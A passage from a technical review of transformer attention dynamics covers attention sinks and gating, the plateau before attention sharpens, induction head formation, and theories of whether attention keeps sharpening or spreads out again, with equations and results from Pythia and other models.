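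The paper's title is broader than its result. The theorems cover stacks of single-head attention layers without feed-forward networks or residual connections. In a full transformer, other components could cancel a head's unwanted output, so the head might not need to output zero. The proof also doesn't establish how small the error must be, when sinks form during training or how many heads need one. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, at least one head had no sink. The theorems therefore can't explain why most heads in OLMo 1B come to favour the first token.

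The task resembles the behaviour of some real heads. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Another, in Llama 2-7B, has varied attention patterns on code but attends to the first token on text like Wikipedia's.

### Gates and very large activations

A gate also lets a head switch off, but it keeps the softmax. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model calculates from the vector at the querying position:

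y′ = y ⊙ sigmoid(xW)

Here *y* is the head's output, *x* is the vector at the querying position, *W* is a learned matrix and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. They compared several versions in a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on 400 billion tokens. The activation column gives the mean of each layer's largest activation.

| Gate | Weight on the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
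|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| One per entry of each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the values, before averaging | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Cannot fall below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The last row supports the explanation best. A gate that can never close leaves the sink almost intact, although it improves perplexity. A gate on the values removes most of the massive activations but leaves much of the sink. Qiu and colleagues write that this gate does not reduce attention to the first token, but in their own figures that attention falls by more than a third.

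Massive activations are therefore only one way that sinks form. When Sun and colleagues changed the normalisation in their 7B models, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 92, but the share of heads with sinks fell only from 46.0 to 42.0 per cent. When they replaced normalisation with a function that limits each entry separately, the largest activation was 153 and the share rose to 61.0 per cent. Gates that responded to the current text removed most sinks in their models too, provided each head had its own gate. Gates with fixed settings left the share above 41 per cent.

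Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, compared gated and ungated models during training and found that attention became much more concentrated on the first token without the gate. *Qwen3-Next*, a production model family, already uses this type of gate. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that tests of gating stop at texts of 128,000 tokens, a limit that matters less for small models with short contexts.

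### Does attention become more diffuse without sinks?

A gated head still uses a softmax, so any weight that leaves the first token has to go to other tokens. If a row puts 46.7 per cent of its weight on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 50 others, its entropy is 2.78 nats, an effective number of 16 tokens. If the first token's share drops to 4.8 per cent and the rest is still spread evenly, entropy rises to 3.92 nats and the effective number to 50. The row looks three times as diffuse, though the relative weights of the other 50 tokens haven't changed.

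Those preferences could also sharpen. To keep the row's entropy at 2.78 nats, the weight outside the first token would have to concentrate on the equivalent of about 15 tokens instead of 50. Qiu and colleagues found some sharpening in the last layer, where the gated model attended even more strongly to individual tokens than the ungated one. In layer 21, the first token's share fell from 83 to 4 per cent. First-token shares alone don't show which effect is larger across the whole model.

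### Should a sink count as sparse attention?

A sink fits the definition of sparsity because the head has learned to put most of its weight on one token. Sinks are also useful to softmax models. Gu and colleagues found that performance dropped significantly when they removed the extra keys that served as sinks in their trained models. Leaving sinks out of a count of sparse heads would therefore miss a large part of what training does to attention.

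A sink lowers a head's entropy whether or not the head has learned to find relevant words. The number of sinks also depends on choices that have little effect on prediction, such as the learning rate or using a sigmoid. Two of Gu's models had similar losses, 3.67 and 3.70, but 6 per cent of heads had sinks in one and 32 per cent in the other.

Not every head with a sink is idle. For example, a head with 0.9 of its weight on a first token of value 0.05, and 0.1 on a nearby token of value 1, gets more than two-thirds of its output from the nearby token. Sun and colleagues observed that heads with sinks mostly give their remaining attention to nearby tokens. When they excluded the first 1,024 positions of each text from the training loss, the share of heads with sinks fell from 46.0 to 13.0 per cent and perplexity stayed at 10.1. They infer that sinks help a head ignore distant text when only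 a short context is useful.

It is better to count sinks as sparse attention but report them separately, both for individual rows and for averages. A head might give the first token 0.95 of its weight in nine rows out of ten and 0.02 in the tenth, where it attends to a relevant word. Its average weight on the first token would be 0.86, so anyone looking only at the average would label it a first-token head and miss the row where it attends to the relevant word.

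## Why does attention stay diffuse for a while and then sharpen suddenly?

Some heads that learn to find a relevant token spread their attention almost evenly across tokens for a long time, then sharpen quickly. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) propose in *The emergence of sparse attention* that a head gains little by attending to the right token until the model can use what that token contains, and that the model learns to use it only slowly while attention is diffuse. They worked this out mathematically for a toy model and then tested it on small transformers.

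### A task with one relevant token

Each input is a sequence of *T* tokens, and each token is a list of *d* random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/*d*. The correct output depends only on the last token, x(T), through a fixed matrix M:

target = M x(T)

The model has to learn both which position matters and what M is. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024) studies a similar task in which the relevant position varies between inputs.

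The toy model is a single attention layer with most of its parts removed:

output = W [a(1)x(1) + … + a(T)x(T)]

The attention weights a(1) to a(T) come from a softmax over *T* scores. The model learns one score for each position directly, rather than computing the scores from queries and keys as an ordinary head does, so its attention is the same for every input. Training adjusts the scores and the matrix W together to reduce the average squared error.

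Training starts with equal scores and with W at zero. This makes all the irrelevant positions interchangeable, so their scores stay equal and only the gap Δ between the relevant token's score and the others matters. W grows only in the direction of M, so its progress can be described by one number, *w*, which starts at 0 and equals √*d* when W matches M. The whole model therefore reduces to two changing quantities, *w* and Δ.

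The gap determines α, the weight on the relevant token:

α = 1 / [1 + (T − 1) exp(−Δ)]

When Δ is 0, α is 1/*T*, as in uniform attention.

### How the two quantities change

Zucchet and colleagues treat training as continuous, with infinitely small steps and the average loss over all possible inputs. Under these assumptions, the mapping and the gap follow two equations:

dw/dt = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w / [d(T − 1)]

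dΔ/dt = α(1 − α) × {w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w² / [d(T − 1)]}

In both, √*d* − α*w* is the remaining error. The mapping improves in proportion to this error and to the attention on the relevant token. The subtracted term slows this improvement slightly, because a larger mapping also amplifies the irrelevant tokens.

The gap widens in proportion to the remaining error and to *w*. The added term widens it slightly more, because attending less to irrelevant tokens reduces the noise they contribute. The factor α(1 − α) comes from the softmax and keeps the change small while α is near 0 or 1.

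At the start, *w* is 0, so the gap doesn't change. With W at zero, the output is zero wherever the head attends, so moving attention can't reduce the error. The mapping W can improve immediately, however, because the average over all *T* tokens contains a small share, 1/*T*, of the relevant one, which is enough to determine the direction in which W should grow.

To follow the first part of training, Zucchet and colleagues linearise the equations, keeping only the terms that matter while *w* and Δ are small. For large *T* and *d*, this leaves:

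dw/dt ≈ λ(1 + Δ)

dΔ/dt ≈ λw

where λ = 1/(T√d)

Each quantity's rate of change now depends on the other, so a better mapping widens the gap faster, and a wider gap improves the mapping faster. The solution is *w* = sinh(λ*t*) and Δ = cosh(λ*t*) − 1. Early on, *w* is close to λ*t* and Δ is close to (λ*t*)²/2. When λ*t* is 0.1, for instance, *w* is about 0.1 but Δ is only about 0.005.

*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) supports this order with a model whose attention depends on content. The model's task is to decide whether a string of any length contains a particular symbol. One head scores each symbol by its identity, and a linear output layer converts the weighted average into an answer.

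Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that if attention starts uniform and the attention scores get one update before the output layer is trained, the model fails for at least one choice of symbol, however long the output layer then trains. The task becomes learnable if the output layer gets one update before the attention scores do and finishes training afterwards. Training only one of the two parts also fails. These proofs cover schedules that train one part at a time, but when they trained both parts together, the output weights again separated before attention did.

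### How long the plateau lasts

While attention is diffuse, the loss hardly falls. This period is the plateau. Its length depends mainly on 1/λ, or *T*√*d*. In the linearised equations, the loss is approximately ½[1 − λ sinh(2λ*t*)], so the time needed to reduce it by a fraction ε is:

t ≈ (T√d / 2) ln(2εT√d)

Longer sequences prolong the plateau because each token starts with a smaller share of the attention, and larger tokens prolong it because the model has more of M to learn. The formula gives the right trend but overestimates how long the plateau lasts. With *d* = 64, *T* = 256 and ε = 0.8, it gives about 8,300 units of time, roughly three times the estimate from simulations.

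The error arises because the linear equations let α grow in proportion to 1 + Δ, while in a softmax it grows in proportion to exp Δ as long as it is small. Keeping the exponential gives a better estimate:

dw/dt ≈ λ exp Δ

dΔ/dt ≈ λw exp Δ

Dividing one by the other gives dΔ/d*w* = *w*, so Δ = *w*²/2. The mapping therefore grows at the rate λ exp(*w*²/2), which becomes enormous within a time of √(π/2)/λ, or about 1.25*T*√*d*. The plateau should therefore be proportional to *T*√*d*, without the logarithm.

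The simulations agree closely. Zucchet and colleagues define the end of the plateau as the point where the loss has fallen to a fifth of its starting value, and they fitted this law:

plateau = 1.51 × T^0.99 × d^0.49

The exponents are almost exactly the 1 and ½ that the theory predicts. For *d* = 64, the fitted law and the estimate above give:

| Sequence length | *T*√*d* | 1.25*T*√*d* | Fitted plateau |
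|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2,048 | 2,570 | 2,810 |
| 512 | 4,096 | 5,130 | 5,570 |

Doubling the sequence length makes the plateau twice as long, while doubling *d* makes it only about 40 per cent longer. At the learning rate of 1 that was used, one unit of time is roughly one training step.

Solving the two full equations numerically shows how abrupt the change is. The table gives approximate values for *d* = 64 and *T* = 256:

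| Time | Mapping *w* | Weight on the relevant token | Loss, as a share of its starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4% | 100% |
| 1,010 | 0.5 | 0.4% | 99.9% |
| 1,820 | 1.0 | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| 2,310 | 1.5 | 1.3% | 99.5% |
| 2,530 | 2.0 | 3.1% | 98.5% |
| 2,620 | 2.5 | 8.6% | 95% |
| 2,650 | 3.0 | 23% | 83% |
| 2,680 | 4.5 | 78% | 32% |

The weight on the relevant token less than doubles in the first 1,820 units, then rises from 3 to 78 per cent in about 150 units. Checkpoints saved every 1,000 units would show diffuse attention at 2,000 and sharp attention at 3,000, but nothing in between. The mapping improves all along. The gap widens almost from the start and continues to widen after the loss falls, but much more slowly.

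These equations also describe less idealised training reasonably well. Zucchet and colleagues trained the toy model from random starting weights on random batches of 32 inputs, with *T* and *d* both set to 256. In five runs, the loss, the attention and the mapping all stayed close to the predicted curves.

The softmax makes the transition sharper, but a transition can be abrupt without it. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) uses linear attention, which has no softmax, and still finds a long plateau followed by a sudden drop in loss. In those models, too, the attention pattern can improve gradually before the loss drops. Biasing the attention scores towards or away from the correct pattern changed the length of the plateau, which is causal evidence that slow learning of attention prolongs it.

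In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) calculated which attention pattern a one-layer network should learn from a given amount of data on a copying task. With softmax attention, the pattern changes abruptly once there is enough data, whereas with linear attention it develops smoothly after a milder transition. Their theory varies the amount of data instead of the training time, so it complements the plateau equations but doesn't directly confirm them.

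### Two ways that repetition helps

Natural text is more repetitive than independent random tokens. A name may occur several times in one document, and some facts or phrases occur in many documents. Zucchet and colleagues added each kind of repetition to the task separately.

For repetition within a sequence, they placed the relevant token at *B* positions instead of one. Uniform attention then gives it a total weight of *B*/*T* from the start, so the mapping and the gap both receive a stronger signal. The plateau becomes proportional to *T*√*d*/*B*, and the fitted law becomes:

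plateau = 1.51 × (T/B)^0.99 × d^0.49

With *d* = 64, two copies in a sequence of 512 tokens and one copy in a sequence of 256 both give a plateau of about 2,810 units. With multiple copies, the final pattern is also less sparse, because the model can spread its attention over all of them. Tests of this toy model used the same number of copies as training, since a model with fixed positions can't adapt to sequences without them.

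For repetition across sequences, they replaced the relevant token with one particular token in a share *p* of the inputs. This leaves initial attention unchanged, but the model now gets much more practice at mapping that token correctly. As this part of the mapping improves, it gives attention a reason to move to the relevant position. The sharper attention then speeds up the rest of the mapping. Zucchet and colleagues fitted this law, measuring the loss on inputs without the repetition:

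plateau = 2.15 × [T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)]^1.02

When *d* is 64, using the special token in 5 per cent of inputs shortens the plateau by only 3 per cent. Using it in 25 per cent of inputs shortens the plateau by 54 per cent, and using it in 50 per cent shortens it by 76 per cent. As *p* approaches 1, the size of the tokens stops mattering, because the model needs to learn only one output to get started.

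These percentages are more reliable than the plateau lengths themselves. The law for repeated tokens across inputs and the law for copies within a sequence should agree when there is no repetition, but at *d* = 64 and *T* = 4,096 the first gives a plateau about twice as long as the second.

Repetition across inputs helps the toy model leave the plateau sooner, but the model later learns more slowly than it would have otherwise, because fewer examples cover the rest of the mapping. More realistic models can also overfit to the repeated material.

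*Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason why repetition can help. They trained small networks on several artificial tasks and found that repeating a small dataset often led to faster learning than using a large one. In one task, the network had to compute the product of 6 out of 20 inputs, each 1 or −1. The network converged in 1,500 steps on 16,384 examples, but took more than 2,000 on all 1,048,576 possible combinations.

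Balancing the small dataset so that no input was more often 1 than −1 did not remove the advantage. Training first on a small set with random labels helped about as much as using the real labels. The researchers conclude that chance patterns in a small dataset make some layers grow faster relative to others, which speeds up learning. Changing the starting size or learning rate of individual layers removed much of the advantage.

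This differs from the account by Zucchet and colleagues, in which the model learns something correct about the repeated token. Their experiments repeat a single token at the relevant position, while the other experiments repeat whole datasets. In both accounts, the important effect is that one part of the network grows early enough to help another. Both mechanisms could operate in the same model.

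Some evidence also comes from natural text. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how strongly individual training texts influenced the formation of induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then retrained the models through the period when the heads formed. Duplicating the most influential texts, at most 10 per cent of the total, made the heads form sooner. Blocking the updates from those texts delayed or weakened the heads. The same interventions on random texts had no such effect.

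The influential texts were often highly repetitive, including LaTeX, XML and even meaningless repeated strings, as the theory would predict. But repeated text also gives the model more chances to benefit from induction, so this finding doesn't isolate the effect of greater initial attention. Repetition affected the timing more than the outcome, since the altered models eventually reached similar induction scores. Even when Chen and colleagues blocked updates from a random 95 per cent of texts, the scores rose appreciably.

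### Tests on small transformers

Zucchet and colleagues next gave the one-token task to a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer. They moved the relevant token to a random position in each sequence and marked it with an extra input, so the heads had to use content to find it. The model had feed-forward networks and ordinary queries and keys, but no layer normalisation.

The loss again stayed on a plateau and then fell sharply. Averaged over the settings they tried, the plateau followed this law, measured in training steps:

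plateau = 0.76 × d^1.29 × (T/B)^0.80

With *d* = 64 and one copy of the relevant token, this gives a plateau of about 13,700 steps for 256 tokens and 23,900 for 512. Doubling the sequence length multiplies the plateau by 1.7, compared with 2 in the toy model. Doubling the token size *d* multiplies it by 2.4 instead of 1.4, so token size matters much more here.

Part of the difference comes from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, makes each update proportional to the gradient. Adam, which Zucchet and colleagues used in their main transformer experiments, rescales the update for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. They compared the two in a transformer with one layer and one head:

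| Model and optimiser | Exponent of *d* | Exponent of *T* |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, gradient descent | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| One layer, one head, SGD | 1.44 | 1.07 |
| One layer, one head, Adam | 1.31 | 0.57 |
| Two layers, four heads, Adam | 1.29 | 0.80 |

In the hardest settings, Adam shortened the plateau by a factor of almost 100. A likely reason is that attention receives tiny gradients at first, and Adam rescales them so that the updates are not as tiny. With SGD, the exponent for sequence length is close to the theoretical value of 1, so Adam probably accounts for much of the weaker effect of length. The toy model does not explain why the exponent for *d* is far above ½ with both optimisers.

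How the model identifies the relevant token also matters. In another comparison, the exponent for *T* was 0.58 when the token's position was random and about 0.3 when it was fixed. Adding the marker made almost no difference when the position was fixed, which suggests the model relied on position and ignored the marker. Heads that can use position may therefore sharpen sooner on long texts than heads that need content, which would fit the early appearance of previous-token heads.

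Doubling the number of heads lengthened the plateau by about 12 per cent and doubling the number of layers by about 4 per cent, but Zucchet and colleagues didn't adjust the learning rate for each model size. Repeating a token across inputs still shortened the plateau, especially for large *d*, though no power law fitted the results well. On some of the longest tasks, the model was still on the plateau when training stopped at 50,000 steps, so the fitted laws may be less reliable for those tasks.

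### When two attention patterns have to form together

An induction head needs a previous-token head to work, so a model has to learn two sparse patterns before it gets the full benefit of either. Zucchet and colleagues tested this with associative recall. Each sequence lists pairs of tokens, then repeats the first token of one pair, and the model has to predict the second. After "Y I A X U R Z Y C A Z", for example, the answer is "Y", because the list contains the pair "Z Y".

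One experiment measured how long transformers with four layers of four heads had to train to reach 5 per cent accuracy. When the queried pair appeared once in each sequence, this time was proportional to the vocabulary size to the power 0.79 and to the number of pairs to the power 2.25. Doubling the vocabulary therefore multiplied the time by 1.7, and doubling the number of pairs multiplied it by 4.8.

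The model improved suddenly only once, even though it needed two attention patterns. Heads in the third layer linked each token to its partner, heads in the fourth layer found the answer, and both groups sharpened at the same time. This fits the results of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), in which Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues held parts of a model's activations fixed during training and traced the sudden formation of induction heads to three interacting subcircuits.

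Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the large exponent for the number of pairs also reflects this dependence, with each attention pattern adding to it. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) provide theoretical support in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They proved that, in a simplified transformer with two layers of one head each, the time to form an induction head grows with the square of the number of pairs, *N*.

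Before either layer has learned anything, the first layer passes on only about 1/*N* of the information that the second layer needs, and the second layer reads only about 1/*N* of the result. The output mapping develops first because it gets a signal of order 1/*N*, while attention takes much longer because its signal is of order 1/*N*². The measured exponent of 2.25 is not far from 2. But the proof depends on strong assumptions, including that all weights start at zero and that only three quantities can change.

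In the proof by Muşat and colleagues, the head that finds the answer also forms before the head that attends to the previous token. Wang and colleagues found the opposite order in a two-layer model trained on the Pile. The difference probably comes from the tasks. In associative recall, attending to the previous token is useful only for induction. In natural text it also helps predict common three-token sequences, which could lead a model to learn it earlier.

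In associative recall, repeating the queried pair within a sequence shortened the wait by up to a factor of 4, and querying certain tokens more often across sequences shortened it by up to a factor of 2. Both figures come from test sequences without repetition. With too much repetition, some models instead learned to choose the most frequent value, which is often correct when the queried pair is repeated and doesn't require searching for the pair. Their accuracy on the test sequences stayed low for a long time, though in some runs it began to rise late in training.

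### From the toy model to Pythia

The toy model has only one head, so it can't show how heads specialise. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) reports that, on tasks with several relevant tokens, all the heads first learned the most useful pattern and only later specialised. On such tasks, Baherwani and colleagues saw the loss fall in a series of sudden drops. A real model may therefore go through several transitions where the toy model has one.

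A model trained on natural text also learns many things at once. While one head is still on its plateau, other parts of the model are improving, so the overall loss can keep falling. This may be why Olsson and colleagues saw only a bump in an otherwise smooth loss curve when induction heads formed. There is also no obvious value of *d* or *T* for a particular ability in Pythia. A relevant name may be ten tokens away in one text and a thousand in another, and an earlier layer may already have made it easier to find. The theory can't yet predict the step at which a given head will sharpen.

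This explanation predicts that a head's output should become useful before its attention sharpens, and the 160M model in *Copying Before Suppression* gives some support for this. Between steps 512 and 2,000, before the sudden rise in attention, the traced head's attention to the target fell by about four-fifths while the effect of its output grew almost sevenfold, so the effect per unit of attention became about 35 times as large. But the effect was small at both steps, and some of the output may have come from other tokens, such as the first mention of the same name.

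The fall in attention doesn't fit the toy model, where the weight on the relevant token never drops below its starting value. The strongest induction head in Pythia 1B had a similar early dip. If both heads first began to attend to something else, part of the delay may have been spent unlearning that pattern.

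## Does attention keep sharpening, or does it spread out again?

Once a head has learned which tokens to attend to, its attention could keep sharpening without limit, settle at some level or spread to other tokens again. Theorists have derived each outcome under different assumptions. In the Pythia checkpoints, attention mostly changes slowly after the first sharpening, and some heads sharpen while others in the same model spread out.

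### How larger weights sharpen a head

Suppose a head gives three tokens scores of 2, 1 and 0. If its query and key weights grow without changing direction, all the scores grow by the same factor. The ranking stays the same, but the top token takes more of the weight:

| Scores multiplied by | Scores | Weights | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |
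| 4 | 8, 4, 0 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.0003 | 0.09 |

Doubling both the query matrix and the key matrix multiplies every score by 4, which is enough to go from the first row to the last. However, scaling can't separate equal scores. Scaling up scores of 2, 2 and 0 moves the weights towards 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and a head with equal scores everywhere stays uniform.

*Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) calls the end point of this process saturation. In a saturated head, the tokens with the highest score share all the attention weight equally. The paper proves that a network approaches saturation if all its parameters keep growing at the same rate.

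To see whether real models behave this way, they measured 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a 220-million-parameter model. The norm of its weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps. The direction of the weights changed less and less from one checkpoint to the next, which they took as a sign that the direction was converging.

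The second observation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random walk has the same two properties. Its distance from the start grows as the square root of time, and each new step eventually changes its direction very little. The proof requires the direction to settle, but a random walk's direction still changes by about 45 degrees between step *t* and step 2*t*. Merrill and colleagues themselves explain the growth by updates that are nearly perpendicular to the current weights, as they would be in a random walk.

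They also tested saturation directly by multiplying all of a model's weights by 1,000 and comparing its internal vectors before and after. A cosine similarity of 1 means the vectors still point the same way. In the final layer, the similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet but 0.65 for RoBERTa. It was 1.00 for small language models with 38 million parameters. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) places this saturation early in training, though the original results are only for models at the end of a five-epoch run.

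Most heads in these small models attended to either about one position or about 41, the average number available in an 83-token text. A saturated head can therefore still spread its attention over every available position. Merrill and colleagues counted positions after multiplying the models' weights, so the heads in the original models may have been less extreme.

Layer normalisation limits how much growth elsewhere in the model affects a head. Pythia rescales each residual vector before computing queries and keys, so the scores would stay the same if earlier layers made that vector ten times as long. But the normalisation step also has learned multipliers. If these double along with the query and key matrices, the scores become 16 times as large.

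Weight decay opposes growth more directly. In one-epoch runs, Merrill and colleagues found that strong decay could stop the norm from growing, but that growth was still likely at 0.01, a common setting. Decay may matter more once a head is sharp, because the gradient passing through the softmax is then too small to oppose the decay much. However, moderately stronger decay gave more heads a sink in experiments by Gu and colleagues, so decay doesn't simply make attention diffuse.

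### Which token wins in the limit

As its weights grow, a head concentrates more of its attention on the tokens it already ranks highest. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies how training determines that ranking. The model in the paper has one attention layer and is trained to classify each input as +1 or −1. Each token has a key and a single number as its value, and the output is the attention-weighted average of these values. The values stay fixed while training adjusts one query vector, *p*. The most useful token in an input is the one with the highest value if the correct label is +1, or the lowest value if it is −1.

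Many query vectors could rank that token first. Gradient descent tends towards the direction of the shortest vector that gives it a lead of at least 1 over every other token:

minimise ‖p‖ subject to p · (k_best − k_other) ≥ 1, for every other token in every training input

This is the maximum-margin solution, as in a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Suppose the most useful token has the key (1, 1) and two others have the keys (0, 1) and (1, 0). The solution is *p* = (1, 1). The scores are then 2, 1 and 1, and the top token gets 58 per cent of the weight. Making *p* five times as long raises that to 99 per cent. Pointing *p* in any other direction, at the same length, would reduce the top token's lead over at least one of the others, and when attention is sharp, the token with the second-highest score causes most of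 the remaining error.

The theorems require a loss that always falls as the output moves towards the correct label, with a slope that is bounded and doesn't change too abruptly. They also require that some query can separate the chosen tokens from the rest. If each input has a single most useful token, the best query of length at most *R* approaches the maximum-margin direction as *R* grows.

The results for gradient descent require more assumptions. If all the less useful tokens in an input are equally useful, sufficiently small steps make the query grow without limit. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that its direction converges to the best solution from any starting point, but only for a single training input. With arbitrary tokens, the query converges in direction to a locally optimal solution if its initial length is large enough and its initial direction is close enough to that solution's.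 A head can therefore settle on a token that is more useful than its closest alternatives but not the most useful in the text.

Even where these assumptions hold, late sharpening should be slow. Once the head is sharp, its gradient shrinks roughly as exp(−Δ), where Δ is the top token's lead, so with ordinary gradient descent Δ grows only as the logarithm of training time. The last 98 per cent of training multiplies the elapsed time by fifty, which adds about 3.9 points to the lead. Normalising each update's size sped up sharpening in Tarzanagh's synthetic experiments, so an optimiser such as Adam, which also rescales updates, could sharpen attention faster.

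They also trained an image classifier for 400 epochs and found that the attention of its last layer became sparser as its combined query-key matrix grew. This fits the theory, but some other change during training could have caused both, and the attention map was averaged over 12 heads.

Text rarely meets the theorems' conditions. Several earlier tokens may be useful together, and the same context can have different continuations. If the right answer is a recent name in most texts and an older name in a few, and nothing distinguishes the cases, a head may do best by keeping some weight on both names. Minimizing the loss then doesn't require the gap between their scores to keep growing.

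### A theory in which attention nearly freezes

*Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) predicts that attention narrows and then almost stops changing. It analyses a one-layer transformer without position information, assuming very long texts and an output layer that learns much faster than attention.

Suppose a text ends in "the" and the next word is either "goal" or "verdict". "Striker" appears only in texts where "goal" comes next, and "judge" only where "verdict" does, while "and" appears in both. Once the output layer learns which words predict which continuation, attending to "and" dilutes the useful information, so training lowers its attention score and raises those of "striker" and "judge". The proof that a shared word loses attention needs extra conditions when there is more than one such word.

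Among the distinctive words, the most frequent gains most. If *r* is the ratio of total attention on the leading word to that on another distinctive word, then:

r(t)² − 1 = χ(t) × [r(0)² − 1]

Here χ is a growth factor that starts at 1. If "striker" is twice as common as "keeper" and both predict "goal", *r* starts at 2 and rises to about 5.6 by the time χ reaches 10. If the two words were equally common, *r* would stay at 1.

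The signal that trains attention shrinks along with the output layer's errors. Attention's learning slows after about 2*K* ln *M*/η steps, where *K* is the number of possible next tokens, *M* is the vocabulary size and η is the output layer's learning rate. With 10 possible next tokens, a vocabulary of 1,000 and a learning rate of 0.5, this is about 280 steps. After that, the growth factor increases only logarithmically. The logarithmic growth result relies on further approximations, including a single shared word and the same final token in every text.

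Raising only the output layer's learning rate makes attention freeze earlier and stay more diffuse, while raising the attention layer's learning rate as well makes attention sparser. Tian and colleagues confirmed this pattern on synthetic data. They also trained one-layer and three-layer transformers on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and found that first-layer attention became sparse and then froze, even though the learning rate stayed constant.

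Attention in the first layer of the 573-million-parameter model in *Sparse Growing Transformer* stayed almost uniform throughout training. Tian and colleagues' theory assumes stochastic gradient descent. When they used Adam on synthetic data, the learning rate affected which distinctive tokens the head selected.

### A theory in which attention spreads out again

*JoMA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study, adds a feed-forward layer above attention and allows that layer to be nonlinear. It predicts that attention becomes sparse at first, then denser.

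The prediction comes from a link between the two layers. Let *v*(j, k) be the strength of the connection from token *j* to hidden unit *k* in the feed-forward layer. If training starts from zero, the attention score for token *j* is:

z(j) = ½ [v(j, 1)² + v(j, 2)² + …]

A token therefore gains attention as the feed-forward layer learns to use it. This exact relation holds for a form of attention that exponentiates scores and divides the results by a constant. A similar relation holds for ordinary softmax attention, but it has an extra term and requires stronger assumptions.

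With one hidden unit and no nonlinearity, each connection grows at a rate proportional to exp(*v*²/2). Growth feeds on itself, so one token pulls away while the others level off, and attention keeps sharpening. With a nonlinearity, a hidden unit comes to match a typical combination of tokens, and each connection instead approaches a finite target μ:

dv/dt ∝ (μ − v) exp(v²/2)

Tokens that often occur with the querying token have larger targets. Their connections grow faster because the exponential is larger, and then they stop. Less frequent tokens keep growing and regain some attention. Solving the equation numerically for two tokens with targets of 3 and 2.5, and turning their scores into softmax weights, gives:

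| Time | First connection | Second connection | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.61 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 88% |
| 0.69 | 3.0 | 1.75 | 95% |
| 0.76 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 92% |
| 0.83 | 3.0 | 2.25 | 88% |
| Much later | 3.0 | 2.5 | 80% |

These targets are larger than the derivation strictly allows. It fixes the vector of connections at length 1, so a single hidden unit can give one token a lead of at most 0.5 points. Many units would have to act together to produce attention this sharp. The derivation also assumes that the gradient from higher layers stays constant on average and that token vectors are perpendicular.

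Tian and colleagues suggest that the delay helps deep models. A lower layer first combines tokens that often occur together, and higher layers can relate these combinations to each other before the lower layer learns weaker, possibly misleading associations.

In one-layer models trained from scratch on WikiText, attention entropy fell and then rose, much as predicted. Multilayer models showed a similar curve in their top layers, but entropy stayed low in the bottom layers. High learning rates instead made attention extremely sparse, and the runs that followed the predicted curve had the lowest validation loss.

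The evidence from public checkpoints is weaker. Tian and colleagues ran WikiText through checkpoints of Meta's OPT-2.7B and of Pythia 70M, 1.4B and 6.9B. They acknowledge that the fall and rebound were less pronounced in attention. The stable rank of the matrix leading into the feed-forward hidden units rebounded more clearly in the top layers, but in the bottom layers it fell without rebounding.

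Stable rank measures how many directions a matrix uses substantially. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.02, and three equal values give 3. Tian and colleagues prefer this measure because it doesn't depend on the choice of text. But a rebound in feed-forward weights is evidence of a rebound in attention only if the theory's link between them holds in these models. The test also needs to establish that link.

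### QK weights across the Pythia checkpoints

Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) tracked weight norms in Pythia models from 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The norms of the feed-forward weights rose quickly, peaked after about 20,000 to 40,000 steps, and then declined, though less so in larger models. The norms of the combined query, key and value weights varied much more between layers. In some layers they grew fast and then levelled off or declined, and they became largest in the final layers.

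Conjecture suggested that weight decay caused the declines. It also noted that a model could shrink its weight matrices while enlarging the multipliers in its layer normalisation, to which weight decay is not usually applied. A falling norm therefore doesn't prove that attention scores are falling. The study pooled value weights with queries and keys, and began at step 1,000. It used the preliminary release of Pythia, so its step numbers may not match those of the current checkpoints.

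*Training Dynamics of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post still marked as work in progress, tracks the QK matrix of each of the 384 heads in Pythia 1.4B across 154 checkpoints. In most heads, the stable rank drops suddenly early in training as a few directions come to dominate. It usually reaches its minimum before step 20,000, then recovers slowly and levels off.

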